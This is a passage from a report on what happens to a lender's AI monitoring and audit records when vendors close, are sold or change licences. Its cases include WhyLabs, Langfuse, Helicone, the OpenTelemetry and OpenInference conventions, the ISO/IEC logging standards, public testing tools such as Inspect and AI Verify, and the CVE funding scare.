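Open-source code still needs someone to run it. If a vendor closed its hosted service and published the program behind it, the lender would have to rebuild the service, just as it would with code from escrow, and then fix security faults for as long as it used the program. It would also have to work out things that the vendor's engineers knew but never wrote down, such as why a nightly job has to finish before the alerts go out. This takes very little work for a small library that an analyst runs on a laptop, but for a platform that has to receive records day and night, it can cost more than the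 old subscription.

### WhyLabs after Apple hired its staff

WhyLabs, founded in Seattle in 2019, made its monitoring platform open source on 23 January 2025. According to its documentation, existing customers could use the hosted version until 9 March. That gave them 45 days, compared with 53 for Humanloop's customers, although WhyLabs may have warned its own customers privately before January.

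Neither WhyLabs nor Apple announced a deal. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, inferred the acquisition from clues such as an investor's web page that listed WhyLabs as acquired in 2025. Apple confirmed the deal in a filing under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology platforms report their acquisitions to the European Commission. Boyce (2025), in *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators*, reported Apple's filing on 26 May, 11 weeks after the hosted service shut down.

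The Commission's record, which GeekWire quotes, dates the deal to 24 January. Apple acquired the right to hire certain WhyLabs employees in the Americas and a "non-exclusive, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable license" to the company's intellectual property. Apple therefore did not buy the company, although press reports call the deal an acquisition and the earlier table of sales lists it as a company purchase. All four founders joined Apple, and WhyLabs wrote on its website that it was discontinuing operations.

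According to the record, Apple's licence was non-exclusive. This matters to customers because it left WhyLabs free to license the same code to everyone else, which it did under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. If Apple had bought the code outright, Apple would have decided whether to publish it.

The published platform is not quite complete, because some of its dashboards draw their charts with Highcharts, a commercial product. Anyone who wants to build the platform has to buy a Highcharts licence, run a script that restores the links to it, and add the missing components. WhyLabs does not accept code from outsiders, take feature requests or fix reported faults, though users may repair their own copies. It offered data exports only to enterprise customers with an active subscription, and did not promise customers on its free plan any way to retrieve their history.

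WhyLabs' best-known code is whylogs, the library that produces its statistical profiles. On GitHub, whylogs had about 2,800 stars, while the platform that stores the profiles and sends the alerts had 66.

Development of whylogs appears to have stopped. WhyLabs published 173 releases, but the latest on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, is still version 1.6.4, which dates from around the time of the Apple deal. Ecosyste.ms counts 27 contributors, three of whom made 68% of the changes. It also lists no open issues, which are users' reports of faults or requests for improvements. This does not show that anyone fixed the faults, because the project uses a program that labels neglected issues as stale and normally closes them, and 47 of the 110 issues carry that label. WhyLabs's introduction to whylogs still recommends the free plan on its hosted service, which suggests that nobody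 has revised the page since the closure.

A former customer can still use whylogs without the WhyLabs platform. An analyst can profile March's applications and the reference period separately, then produce a drift report comparing the two. ZenML's *Whylogs* still explains how to do this in ZenML, and advises users who need the rest of WhyLabs to consider hosting it themselves.

The customer has to run the platform to get back the alerts and dashboards. BigDATAwire reported in 2022 that WhyLabs relied on Apache Spark and Apache Druid, programs that process and search large amounts of data across several machines. WhyLabs may have replaced them since. Even so, a customer would have to provide storage, user accounts and email, point its copies of whylogs at the new address, and watch for security flaws in everything the platform depends on. The developers' list of exact package versions for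 whylogs alone has 213 entries, including packages needed only for development.

The customer should also keep its own copies of the installation files. WhyLabs distributes some of them, including those for its language-model monitoring library LangKit, from a company account online. If someone closes that account, customers will have the same problem Neptune's self-hosted customers had when Neptune deleted its container images.

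### What ClickHouse and Mintlify promised

ClickHouse, which makes the database Langfuse runs on, bought Langfuse in January 2026. The company promised that Langfuse's core features would keep their MIT licence, that the hosted service would continue as a separate product with the same support, and that for existing installations "nothing changes" (ClickHouse, 2026). ClickHouse has a commercial reason to look after Langfuse, because every new installation uses its database.

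ClickHouse has kept the first two promises. Langfuse still publishes its main features under the MIT licence and releases new versions several times a week. LearnWithHasan's *Langfuse* (2026), a page that tracks the project from outside, recorded three new versions between 5 and 7 August.

The third promise held for about seven months. On 17 August, Langfuse (2026) announced version 4 and gave hosted customers 91 days, until 16 November, to stop using the older connections, which it then removed. Each version of Langfuse's server normally works with the current and previous generations of the code that customers build into their own applications, but Langfuse's *Versions & Compatibility* says version 4 is an exception. Self-hosted customers can stay on version 3, but Langfuse plans to stop issuing security patches for it at the end of January 2027.

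These changes come from investment in the project. Version 4, for example, added alerts. But users also have to do work to keep up with an active project. If the lender installed Langfuse as a fallback and left it alone for a year, it could have a server with no security fixes and an application that no longer connects to the current version.

The free version also lacks some functions an auditor would want. Customers who host Langfuse themselves need a paid licence for extended audit logging and rules on how long to keep data. They can read the code for these functions, but it will not run without a licence key. A lender relying on the free version would have the chatbot's answers but a weaker record of which employees had changed its settings.

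Helicone's customers received a more limited promise. When the documentation company Mintlify bought Helicone in March 2026, Gottdank (2026) wrote in *Helicone is joining Mintlify* that the service would stay up "for the foreseeable future" in maintenance mode, with security updates, bug fixes and support for new models. Han Wang, a co-founder of Mintlify, made the same promise and added that Mintlify would help every customer move to another platform. Neither gave an end date, but the offer to help every customer leave suggests that Mintlify did not expect to run the service for many years.

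Work on Helicone appears to have continued for the first two months. beam's *Is Helicone/helicone still actively maintained?* (2026) dates the latest code change to 2 May, 20 days before beam's check. Beam classes the project as "stable", but this mainly means that its activity score, only 0.8 out of 10, had stayed consistent for a week. Helicone's public changelog (2025) already carried a banner about the sale, but its newest entry was from the previous November. The developers may have added support for new models without listing it there. It is unclear whether Mintlify has kept its promise since May.

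Customers have more to lose if Helicone closes than if most monitoring tools do, because it usually works as a gateway. A customer's chatbot sends each question to Helicone, which records it and passes it to the language model, so the chatbot stops working if the gateway does. Langfuse, a competitor, points out this difference in a guide for Helicone customers. Its own software normally collects records without sitting between the chatbot and the model, although it now offers an optional gateway too. Langfuse wants to win these customers, but its advice to export Helicone data early is sensible.

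Customers can host both Langfuse and Helicone themselves. Langfuse consists of two programs and four storage systems, and can run without internet access once installed. Helicone's instructions give the number of services as five but list six. Helicone publishes the files for a simple installation, but customers have to email the company for those designed for large organisations. A lender that might need those files should ask for them now, while Helicone still has staff to answer.

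### TruLens, Seldon and SHAP

TruLens, the free library that TruEra published before selling its technology, survived because Snowflake had a use for it. Snowflake took over its development, kept the code open source, released version 1.0 later in 2024 and built the library into its own product for checking language-model applications. But having the TruLens code did not help banks replace the separate, paid TruEra product they had used to monitor credit models.

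Seldon, a London company that makes software for running models, remained independent, but in January 2024 it moved several products from the open-source Apache 2.0 licence to the Business Source License. They included Alibi Detect, which measures drift, and Alibi Explain, which produces explanations. Under the new licence, anyone can read the code and experiment with it, but a company that uses it in production has to pay. Each version becomes open source within four years of its publication.

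A lender that already used Alibi Detect could keep the last Apache version without paying, but it would have to do without Seldon's later fixes or write its own. The software kept working after the licence changed, so the lender had time to compare Seldon's price with the cost of switching tools. Customers of a closed hosted service often do not have that time.

SHAP kept its owner and its licence but ran short of maintainers. Its creator, Scott Lundberg, published version 0.41 in June 2022, and the next version did not appear until July 2023. Meanwhile, NumPy, a mathematical library that SHAP depends on, removed some old names for data types that SHAP still used, so parts of SHAP failed with the new NumPy. Users could avoid the fault by keeping an older NumPy, but only until another program on the same machine needed the new one.

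Volunteers repaired SHAP in a fork, a separate copy of a project that other people develop. Lundberg then let them merge their repairs into the original, which moved to a shared account with several maintainers. Volunteers could not have rescued a closed product this way without its owner's help. But SHAP also had about 20,000 stars on GitHub in 2023, so many capable programmers wanted it to work. Anyone may also fork WhyLabs' platform under its licence, but it has only 66 stars, and few people have a reason to do the work.

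### Who looks after the fairness libraries

AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn both started at large companies that later gave up sole control. IBM handed AI Fairness 360 to the LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2020. The foundation acts as a neutral host but does not supply programmers, and IBM's staff continued to do much of the work. The project released version 0.6.1 in April 2024 and had not released another version a year later.

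Fairlearn began at Microsoft and adopted community governance in 2021. Its maintainers have included Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology and Adrin Jalali, who also works on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They released new versions in 2024 and 2025. Fairlearn therefore seems less likely to stall if one employer loses interest, though its maintainers can still run out of time unless someone, such as a public funder, pays them.

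Slow releases matter less for a fairness metric than for a monitoring platform, because the metric's arithmetic does not change. But both libraries also contain methods for making a model fairer, and these rely on other packages that do change, as SHAP relied on NumPy. A lender that uses those methods should check who approved the latest changes to the library, and when, before assuming that someone will fix the next fault.

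### How to test a fallback

A lender can learn a good deal about a fallback from its licence and public code before installing anything.

| Check | WhyLabs platform | Langfuse | Helicone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence allows business use | Yes, but some charts need a paid Highcharts licence | Yes for core features; extended audit logging needs a paid licence | Yes |
| Server code is complete | All except the Highcharts parts | Yes | Yes, but some installation files come only on request |
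| Releases are recent | WhyLabs plans no fixes | Several a week | Code changed in May 2026; later activity unclear |
| Several people maintain it | Founders went to Apple; no outside contributions | Team at ClickHouse, with outside contributors | Team moved to Mintlify to work on other products |

Langfuse does best on these checks, but its main developers all work for one company, ClickHouse. If ClickHouse abandoned Langfuse, others could fork the core, but the lender would have to wait for them to organise, as SHAP's users did, or maintain its own copy.

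The lender then needs to store on its own machines everything needed to install the tool: the code, the container images, the packages they depend on, any licence keys and the documentation. It should record the exact version of each part, because the newest version of one may not work with an older version of another.

Finally, it should try to restore the service. An engineer who did not set up the original starts with an empty machine, blocks its access to the vendor's servers and follows the written instructions. Blocking access reveals hidden connections, such as Neptune's check of an online store at every restart. Because the engineer is new to the setup, the test also reveals steps that a colleague remembers but never wrote down. The engineer then loads the latest export, confirms that March's drift index is still 0.17 and opens the analyst's note on the alert. Finally, a test record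 that crosses the limit should trigger an email to the credit-risk team.

The trial also shows how long the fallback would take to set up and how much work it would need afterwards. If the trial takes three weeks, the lender has to plan for at least three weeks without monitoring. If the restored copy then needs two days of an engineer's time each month, the lender can compare those 24 days a year with the price of another hosted tool. The lender should repeat the trial after every major new version, since a copy of Langfuse 3 that worked in July 2026 would need changes to its database and connections before it could move to version 4.

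A lender with only one credit model may decide restoring a whole platform is not worth the trouble. A short script would cover its most important checks by calculating the monthly drift index and acceptance rates, saving the results and emailing the team. The script would have no dashboard, but one analyst could maintain it and another could read all of it in an afternoon.

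## What open standards can and cannot preserve

A fallback tool is of little use to the lender if it cannot read the old tool's records. Open standards, which are published formats or methods that any vendor may implement, can help. If both tools use the same labels for the chatbot's records, the lender can move the records without writing a translation program. But tools that use the same labels can still calculate different figures from the same data, and a shared format doesn't show whether an auditor understands the evidence.

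### Five layers of the problem

| Layer | What people have to agree on | Standard that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Which events the software records, and how it sends them | OpenTelemetry for sending; ISO/IEC 24970 for choosing events |
| Naming | What to call each field in a record | OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions; OpenInference |
| Calculation | The formula and settings behind each measure | None of the standards in this table |
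| Packaging | How to keep records, settings and approvals together | ISO/IEC 24970, in part |
| Competence | Whether an auditor can judge the evidence | ISO/IEC 42006, for one kind of audit |

ISO and IEC are international standards bodies that jointly publish the numbered standards. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides free code for recording what software does and agreed names for the records. Competing monitoring vendors contribute to it.

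The gap at the calculation layer changed the lender's March drift index from 0.17 to 0.02. ISO and IEC have published a technical report describing fairness metrics, but such reports contain no requirements, and no international standard is likely to specify one lender's income bands.

### One record of a model call

Suppose a customer asks the lender's chatbot whether they can delay a payment. The chatbot sends the question to a language model, and the recording code produces a record of that one operation, which OpenTelemetry calls a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines more than 20 fields for such a call. The table shows the ones an auditor would most likely want, with example values.

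| Field | Value | Must the code send it? | What a reader could get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | chat | Yes | A tool may not recognise an unusual operation |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | openai | Yes | Another company's model may have answered |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | gpt-4 | If available | This is the model the chatbot asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | gpt-4-0613 | Recommended | A tool may display the requested name instead |
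| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 1,200 | Recommended | A tool may add the cached tokens a second time |
| `gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens` | 900 | Recommended | A tool may look for a slightly different name |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | stop | Recommended | A tool may have room for only one reason |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Absent | No; off by default | A missing answer may only mean that nobody recorded it |

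Many companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so the recording code may list the provider as "openai" when the model belongs to another company.

Suppose the lender sends this record to two tools. One displays the fields under OpenTelemetry's names. The other, Arize AX, translates them on arrival into Arize's own format, OpenInference. Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds* sets out the translation field by field.

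The first tool shows the model as gpt-4-0613, but Arize's model-name field shows gpt-4, because Arize fills that field with the requested name and puts the exact version in a general output field. If the provider replaces the version behind the name "gpt-4", a chart sorted by Arize's model name will not show the change, even if the chatbot's answers get worse that day.

Arize can also leave blank the field that records why an answer ended. If the chatbot requests two alternative answers, one may end normally while the other hits the length limit. OpenTelemetry's field holds both reasons, but OpenInference has room for only one, so Arize writes neither. An auditor counting answers cut short by the length limit would miss the second answer.

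Token counts, which measure text in short pieces, can go wrong too. Of the 1,200 input tokens in the example, the provider reused 900 from a cache. OpenTelemetry's total should already include those 900, so a tool that adds cached tokens to the total would report 2,100. Arize's published translation also uses the name `cache_read_input_tokens`, with an underscore where OpenTelemetry has a full stop. Arize's software may accept both spellings, but if it follows its documentation exactly, it will leave its own field for cached tokens empty.

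In these cases, Arize AX keeps the original fields beside the translated ones, according to Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions*, so an analyst who knows about the differences can check them. Phoenix, Arize's free tool, also accepts OpenTelemetry records, but Arize warns users that it displays them differently from OpenInference records. Two tools from the same company can therefore present the same record differently.

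The biggest omission from the record is the conversation. OpenTelemetry advises programmers not to capture instructions, questions or answers unless the user asks for them, because such text is bulky and often private. For live systems with a lot of text or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference in the span. But the specification still has a "TODO" where it should explain how to write that reference, so a new tool may be unable to find the answers even if the lender has kept them all.

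The conventions cover the lender's credit model even less. They list operations such as chatting, retrieving documents and running an agent's tools, but not scoring a loan application. OpenTelemetry's code can carry a credit record, but the lender and its vendor have to make up their own names for the income, the score and the cut-off.

### A format still in development

OpenTelemetry labels its generative AI conventions "Development", which means their names and structures can still change. Version 1.37, released in mid-2025, reorganised how records hold messages, and `gen_ai.provider.name` has replaced the older field `gen_ai.system`. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry told programmers whose code used version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending the old form unless the user switches on the new one.

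This protects existing dashboards but causes problems when a company combines records. Suppose one team at the lender built its chatbot in 2024 and another built a document assistant in 2026. A chart that counts calls by `gen_ai.provider.name` could include every call from the assistant and none from the chatbot, without showing an error.

OpenTelemetry has set no date for a stable version of its generative AI conventions. The database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline in May, though it considers the core ideas settled and thinks building on them is a reasonable bet. That month OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the conventions so that they could develop at their own pace. The old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only directs readers there. Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reported that the new repository still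 had no official release on 21 August.

An unstable format is a smaller problem for an archive than for a live dashboard. Old records do not change when OpenTelemetry renames a field, but a later reader needs to know which version of the format the records follow. The lender should record the version with each batch and save a copy of that version's documentation.

### OpenInference after the sale of Arize

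Arize created OpenInference before OpenTelemetry had a usable format for language models. The *OpenInference Tracing Specification* describes it as a way to capture and store what a language model application did, including document searches and the use of outside tools. OpenInference uses OpenTelemetry's code to send records but has its own field names, such as `llm.model_name`. It sorts these records, called spans, into 11 kinds, including one for safety checks on a model's input or output and one for evaluations.

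Arize calls OpenInference stable and promises to give any breaking change a new version number. It also offers ready-made recording code for most popular AI frameworks. A team that wanted stable field names in 2026 therefore had a good reason to choose Arize's format over OpenTelemetry's community conventions. Arize expects the two to converge once OpenTelemetry's conventions become stable.

Dynatrace now owns the company that decides what goes into OpenInference. In its August announcement, Dynatrace wrote that it intended to "contribute to the continued stewardship of OpenInference", and that the format and Phoenix would operate independently after the sale. Dynatrace also promised that nothing would change "immediately". The announcement gave no end date for these arrangements and included no offer to move the format to a neutral foundation. It also carried the usual legal warning that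 the company may not fulfil its intentions.

The sale cannot make old records unreadable, because OpenInference's field names are public and anyone can write a program to read the records. New records depend more on the owner, because model providers keep adding features and somebody has to name the new fields and update the recording code. If Dynatrace assigned fewer engineers to this work, the code might fail after OpenAI or Anthropic changed its software, or keep running without recording the new features. Dynatrace could also prioritize the fields its own products need. Competitors could fork the format, but customers would then have two versions of OpenInference.

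Dynatrace has reasons to look after OpenInference, though. The format brings in developers who may later pay for Dynatrace's products, and it would attract fewer of them if only Dynatrace supported it. OpenTelemetry is safer from a sale because no single vendor controls it, but its working group on generative AI formed in early 2024 and still hasn't produced a stable version.

The lender can reduce its dependence on either format by keeping its own copy. The OpenTelemetry Collector, a free program that receives and forwards records, can send each span to both the vendor and the lender's storage. If the vendor closed, the lender would still have its chatbot's records, but not the alerts, grades and analysts' notes that existed only in the vendor's tool.

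### The logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970 covers which events an AI system should log. National standards bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. It groups the reasons for making a log entry under operation, automated monitoring (which includes model drift and unwanted bias) and human oversight. Under this draft, the lender's March alert would belong in the log, and so would the analyst's review if the lender treated it as human oversight. The AI Act's logging requirements may not cover either.

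The draft does little to make logs portable. It allows logs to be structured, partly structured or free-form, and gives screenshots as an example of free-form entries. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, confirms that the draft imposes no fixed schema. An annex gives an optional sample data structure. The draft also covers drift, bias and six other triggers in about a page, which leaves little room for formulas.

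A customer whose vendor closed would benefit from the draft's requirement that the system's technical documentation, as applicable, specify the data structures of its logs and explain how the organisation chose which events to record. A lender with that documentation could work out what each column in an old export meant, even if it had to write its own program to load the file. VDE explains that the draft also requires outsiders who receive logs to have permission and to be able to keep the logs secure and delete them when they no longer need them.

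A European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and ties it to the AI Act. It covers the events providers need for monitoring after launch, the events deployers need, and what the instructions for use should contain about logging. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act.

On 5 June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for public comment. The catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the Act's log duties begin for credit models. A vendor that waits for the published text would have little time to change its product.

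### What a management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026) is the European edition, dated 18 March 2026. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI.

An organisation can hire a certification body to check that it meets the standard. The auditor may ask who at the lender reviews drift alerts, how long the lender keeps logs and how it manages suppliers. The standard expects an organisation to keep event logs while a system is in use but does not prescribe a file format, so the lender could pass even if its alerts are in a database that only its vendor's program can open.

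A vendor's certificate also doesn't show that a customer could move its records to another vendor. Suppose two certified vendors both record alerts carefully, but one exports them as PDF reports and the other can import only tables. A lender moving from the first to the second would have to retype the alerts or write a program to extract them. Certification may still help indirectly, since an auditor who examines supplier risks could ask what the lender would do if its vendor closed. That would give the lender a reason to write an exit plan, but the plan would still have to deal with the incompatible formats.

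ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. This gives the lender some assurance that its certifier understands AI. The standard doesn't apply when a company hires a firm like ORCAA to assess one recruitment tool, because the firm isn't certifying a management system.

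A separate draft standard, prEN 18286, covers the AI Act's quality-management duties and went out for public comment in October 2025. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 does not replace it, because adopting an international standard in Europe does not by itself create a presumption that a company following it complies with the Act.

### How well the formats work in practice

No known published test has moved a real organisation's assurance records from one tool to another and measured what survived. Most existing evidence is about whether the code that records the data uses the right names, which is an earlier and easier step.

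The broadest comparison comes from Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, a conference talk that ranked 13 programs by how closely their records followed the conventions. Five were in the top group, including Microsoft's and Amazon's agent frameworks. The others failed in different ways:

- Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, so a dashboard could not add up token counts without converting them.
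- OpenLIT wrote "gemini" where the conventions require "gcp.gemini".
- Langfuse and OpenInference came last because they replaced OpenTelemetry's names with their own.

Even OpenTelemetry's own Python code, which was in the top group, sent an older form by default. Groves (2026) warned in the talk's abstract that some teams wrongly believe they send version 1.37 records.

Groves called the ranking "My Personal Totally Objective Tier List", and it includes no scores that another tester could reproduce. Groves also works for Datadog, which competes with Langfuse and Dynatrace, and had worked closely with the developers of Amazon's framework. The specific faults are more useful than the ranking because anyone can check them against a raw record.

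Arize now answers part of the criticism in *GenAI Conformance*, which describes code that writes OpenInference records under both sets of names. A test runs Arize's recording code against imitation model services, then uses OpenTelemetry's checking program, Weaver, to count the official fields that are present and those that are missing. OpenTelemetry's new repository also includes a compliance table for its Python examples. Such tests can catch a misspelled field, but they don't show whether a second tool reads the field correctly or calculates the same result.

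A proper migration test would start with perhaps 1,000 varied records, including failed calls, double answers and calls with missing text. The tester would load them into one tool, export them, load the export into another and compare every field with the original. Both tools would then calculate the same monthly measures. If 99% of the fields survived but the pass rate moved from 90% to 80%, the problem would probably be in the calculation or in a few important fields. Until somebody publishes the results of such a test, customers still have reason to run their own trial when a vendor says it supports OpenTelemetry.

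### Whether to require standards

The best argument for requiring a common format is that it reduces the number of translators needed. If ten tools each have their own format, moving records between every pair takes 90 one-way translators. With a common format, each tool needs one translator for export and one for import, or 20 in all. A small vendor has little reason to write a translator that helps its customers leave, so customers or regulators may have to require one.

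Requiring a standard too early could entrench a bad one. According to Groves, the OpenTelemetry conventions of mid-2024 were sparse and did not cover agents, tools or document searches. A law requiring them then would have made companies adopt a format that could not describe the systems they were about to build. The danger is greater with standard measures. If a regulator made every lender use PSI with the same ten bins, their tools would give consistent results but would all miss the problems that method cannot detect.

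Regulators can avoid much of this danger by requiring vendors to disclose their methods instead of prescribing one. Vendors would export each drift figure with the formula and settings used to calculate it. The lender could still adopt a better measure later, and a new vendor could reproduce the old one.

Large vendors may also dominate the committees. Drafting takes years of meetings, and Dynatrace can spare an engineer more easily than a start-up with 50 employees can. Dynatrace contributes to OpenTelemetry and now owns the company behind OpenInference, so it can influence both formats. That could help them converge faster, or let Dynatrace steer both towards its own products. Small companies can still influence standards, though. Groves notes that OpenTelemetry adopted extensions for recording evaluations from Pydantic AI, a framework made by a much smaller company.

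Optional fields are the most immediate problem. OpenTelemetry requires only two fields, the operation and the provider, in every record of a model call. If the model's name is unavailable, a record containing little more than "chat" and "openai" can follow the specification. It would load into any compatible tool but be almost useless to an auditor.

Some fields should stay optional, because making every field compulsory would force companies to store private conversations they don't need to keep. A customer or regulator can write a profile, which lists the optional fields that become compulsory for a particular use. For the chatbot, the lender's profile might include the exact model that answered, the version of the instructions, the conversation's identifier and a working reference to text in the lender's own storage. The lender can put that list in its next contract and ask the vendor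 for 100 sample records before signing.

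## What public infrastructure could provide

A contract cannot keep an insolvent vendor's servers running, and a single lender has little reason to maintain a fairness library for everyone else. Some researchers and officials therefore want public infrastructure, meaning tools, test services or archives maintained for general use with public money or by a public-interest body. The term covers four proposals, each helping with a different kind of vendor exit.

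| Proposal | What public money pays for | Exit it helps with | What the lender would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly maintained code | Writing a tool, publishing it and fixing its faults | Vendor closes, or drops a function as Fiddler dropped its fairness metrics | Staff and servers to run the code; its old records |
| Public testing service | Testing systems on request, or arranging for others to do it | AI developer buys the testing tool, as OpenAI bought Promptfoo | Monitoring between tests |
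| Archive for audit evidence | Storing reports, or proof that records existed | Vendor closes and deletes its customers' data, as Neptune did | A working tool |
| Grants to maintainers | Wages for people who look after existing open-source code | Owner stops developing code that others still use, as with whylogs | A hosted service, if it relied on one |

Suppose the lender's vendor gives 53 days' notice. With public code, the lender might resume calculating its drift index before the deadline, but it could still lose the report of the March alert. An archive could preserve that report, but it could not send a new alert in June.

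### Inspect, AI Verify and Dioptra

Three governments already publish free software for testing AI. None of the three tools would replace the lender's monitoring service.

| | Inspect | AI Verify | Dioptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds and controls it | UK government, through its AI Security Institute | Singapore's government, through a non-profit foundation that also has corporate members | US government, through its standards institute, NIST |
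| What it tests | Language models and agents | Fairness, explanations and robustness of conventional models; related projects cover generative AI | How well models withstand attacks |
| Who uses it | The institute, AI developers and researchers | Companies testing their own systems | Researchers and model testers; outside use is hard to measure |
| Can it monitor a deployed system? | No, but users can repeat tests on a schedule | No, but users can repeat tests on new data | No |

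A user of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing AI models, supplies a set of questions, chooses how the program puts them to a model, and picks a method of scoring the answers. The introduction on the *Inspect* website lists tests that use tools, run over several turns of conversation, or use a second model to grade the answers. The program saves a log that the user can browse.

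The lender could use Inspect to send the same 200 questions to its chatbot every night. If the model's provider replaced the model and the pass rate fell from 95% to 80%, the lender would know the next morning. But the lender would not learn that customers had begun asking about something new, because Inspect would not receive their questions. *inspect_ai*, an online guide to evaluation software, gives Inspect full marks for safety testing and none for observing live systems. Inspect also has no ready-made drift index for a credit model.

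OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) describes Inspect as a platform for collaboration among researchers, safety organisations, governments and the developers of the most advanced models. Lenders were never its main audience. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the institute published the code in May 2024 and runs many of its own evaluations on it. The institute therefore has its own reason to fix faults. If it stopped, anyone could continue the project under the MIT licence.

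AI Verify is closer to what the lender needs. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed it in consultation with companies that included Google, the bank DBS and Standard Chartered, which was also a TruEra customer. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that more than 50 companies showed interest in a pilot that began in May 2022. The toolkit runs on the user's own systems. Given a model and a file of past applications, it calculates fairness metrics, produces feature attributions and tests how the model performs on altered inputs. It also includes a checklist of procedures. The lender could run these tests every month and save the reports, but it would have to write its own drift check and alerts.

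For generative AI, Singapore takes a different approach by introducing companies to private testers. In a pilot that began in February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the permanent version began on 7 July 2025. The programme covers finished applications, such as the lender's chatbot, but not the models they are built on. The suggested tests check for invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

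The pilot suggests that such a service would be expensive to run. According to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, people had to help at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. A government would need a large expert staff to provide free testing to every lender, but only a small office to make introductions.

Singapore also planned to start accrediting private testing firms in the third quarter of 2026, as GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports. If a lender's tester closed, a list of accredited firms would help the lender find another, but it would not recover the first firm's working papers.

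Dioptra, which NIST released in full in 2024, is software for running experiments on models. A user combines a model, a dataset, an attack and a defence, then measures how much the attack reduces the model's accuracy. A lender might use it to learn whether small changes to an application can turn a refusal into an acceptance. Dioptra records the inputs to each experiment so that others can repeat it, a feature that Neptune's customers paid for. Anyone can download the code without registering, so download records contain little information about who relies on it.

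### How the CVE catalogue nearly stopped

Public services can also stop at short notice. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software security flaw its own number, so that a software maker, a scanning tool and a bank's engineers can all use the same identifier for it. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the catalogue under a contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

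In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE vulnerability database was about to expire. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that MITRE planned to keep the database's website online but add no entries after 16 April. MITRE's Yosry Barsoum expected a break in service to harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and critical infrastructure. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. The public had about a day's notice of the possible break, compared with the 45 days' notice WhyLabs' customers had of its closure.

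The old CVE entries were never in much danger, because many organisations hold copies. The problem was numbering new flaws, which everyone expects one programme to do. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered.

CVE's funding now seems safer. The CVE Board's (2026) minutes of a January 2026 meeting record that there was no "funding cliff" in March and that plans extended well beyond that month. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, CVE used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget and now has a protected budget line, which CVE board member Pete Allor called "a huge change".

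Control has changed less. The 24-member board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions. One member has repeatedly asked to see the contract, but MITRE has refused, so outsiders cannot check how long the funding lasts or what would end it. A lender would not accept such terms from a vendor it considered critical.

Congress could give the programme a firmer legal basis. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported in June on a proposed addition to the 2027 defence bill. Several board members had been uneasy in January about a detailed law, because flexibility had helped the programme work. Officials gave a similar warning in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A short law could guarantee the service and its funding while letting the people who run it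 decide the format of the records.

Records can be poor even with secure funding. In September, CISA published a plan to improve them, by which time the programme had issued more than 67,000 new entries in 2026. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, quotes Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers. Alrich complains that a growing share of new entries lack a machine-readable identifier, so a scanner may be unable to identify which product has the flaw. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck wants CISA to publish quality measures that it could already calculate.

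Others would rather not depend on one government. Several CVE board members created the CVE Foundation, which The Record reports wants a non-profit body with international coordination and several sources of money. The European Union launched its own vulnerability database in May 2025. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes a decentralised numbering system from Luxembourg. These alternatives make it less likely that vulnerability numbering will stop entirely, but if two catalogues number the same flaw differently, somebody has to match the numbers.

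The comparison with CVE only partly applies to AI assurance. Lenders do not all need the same running copy of a monitoring tool, so if Britain stopped funding Inspect, existing users could keep using the version they have. A public testing service or archive would be more like CVE, because its users would all depend on one shared service. They should ask for what they would want from a vendor: a published contract, a notice period and a second organisation that holds a copy.

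### Shared infrastructure or a private market

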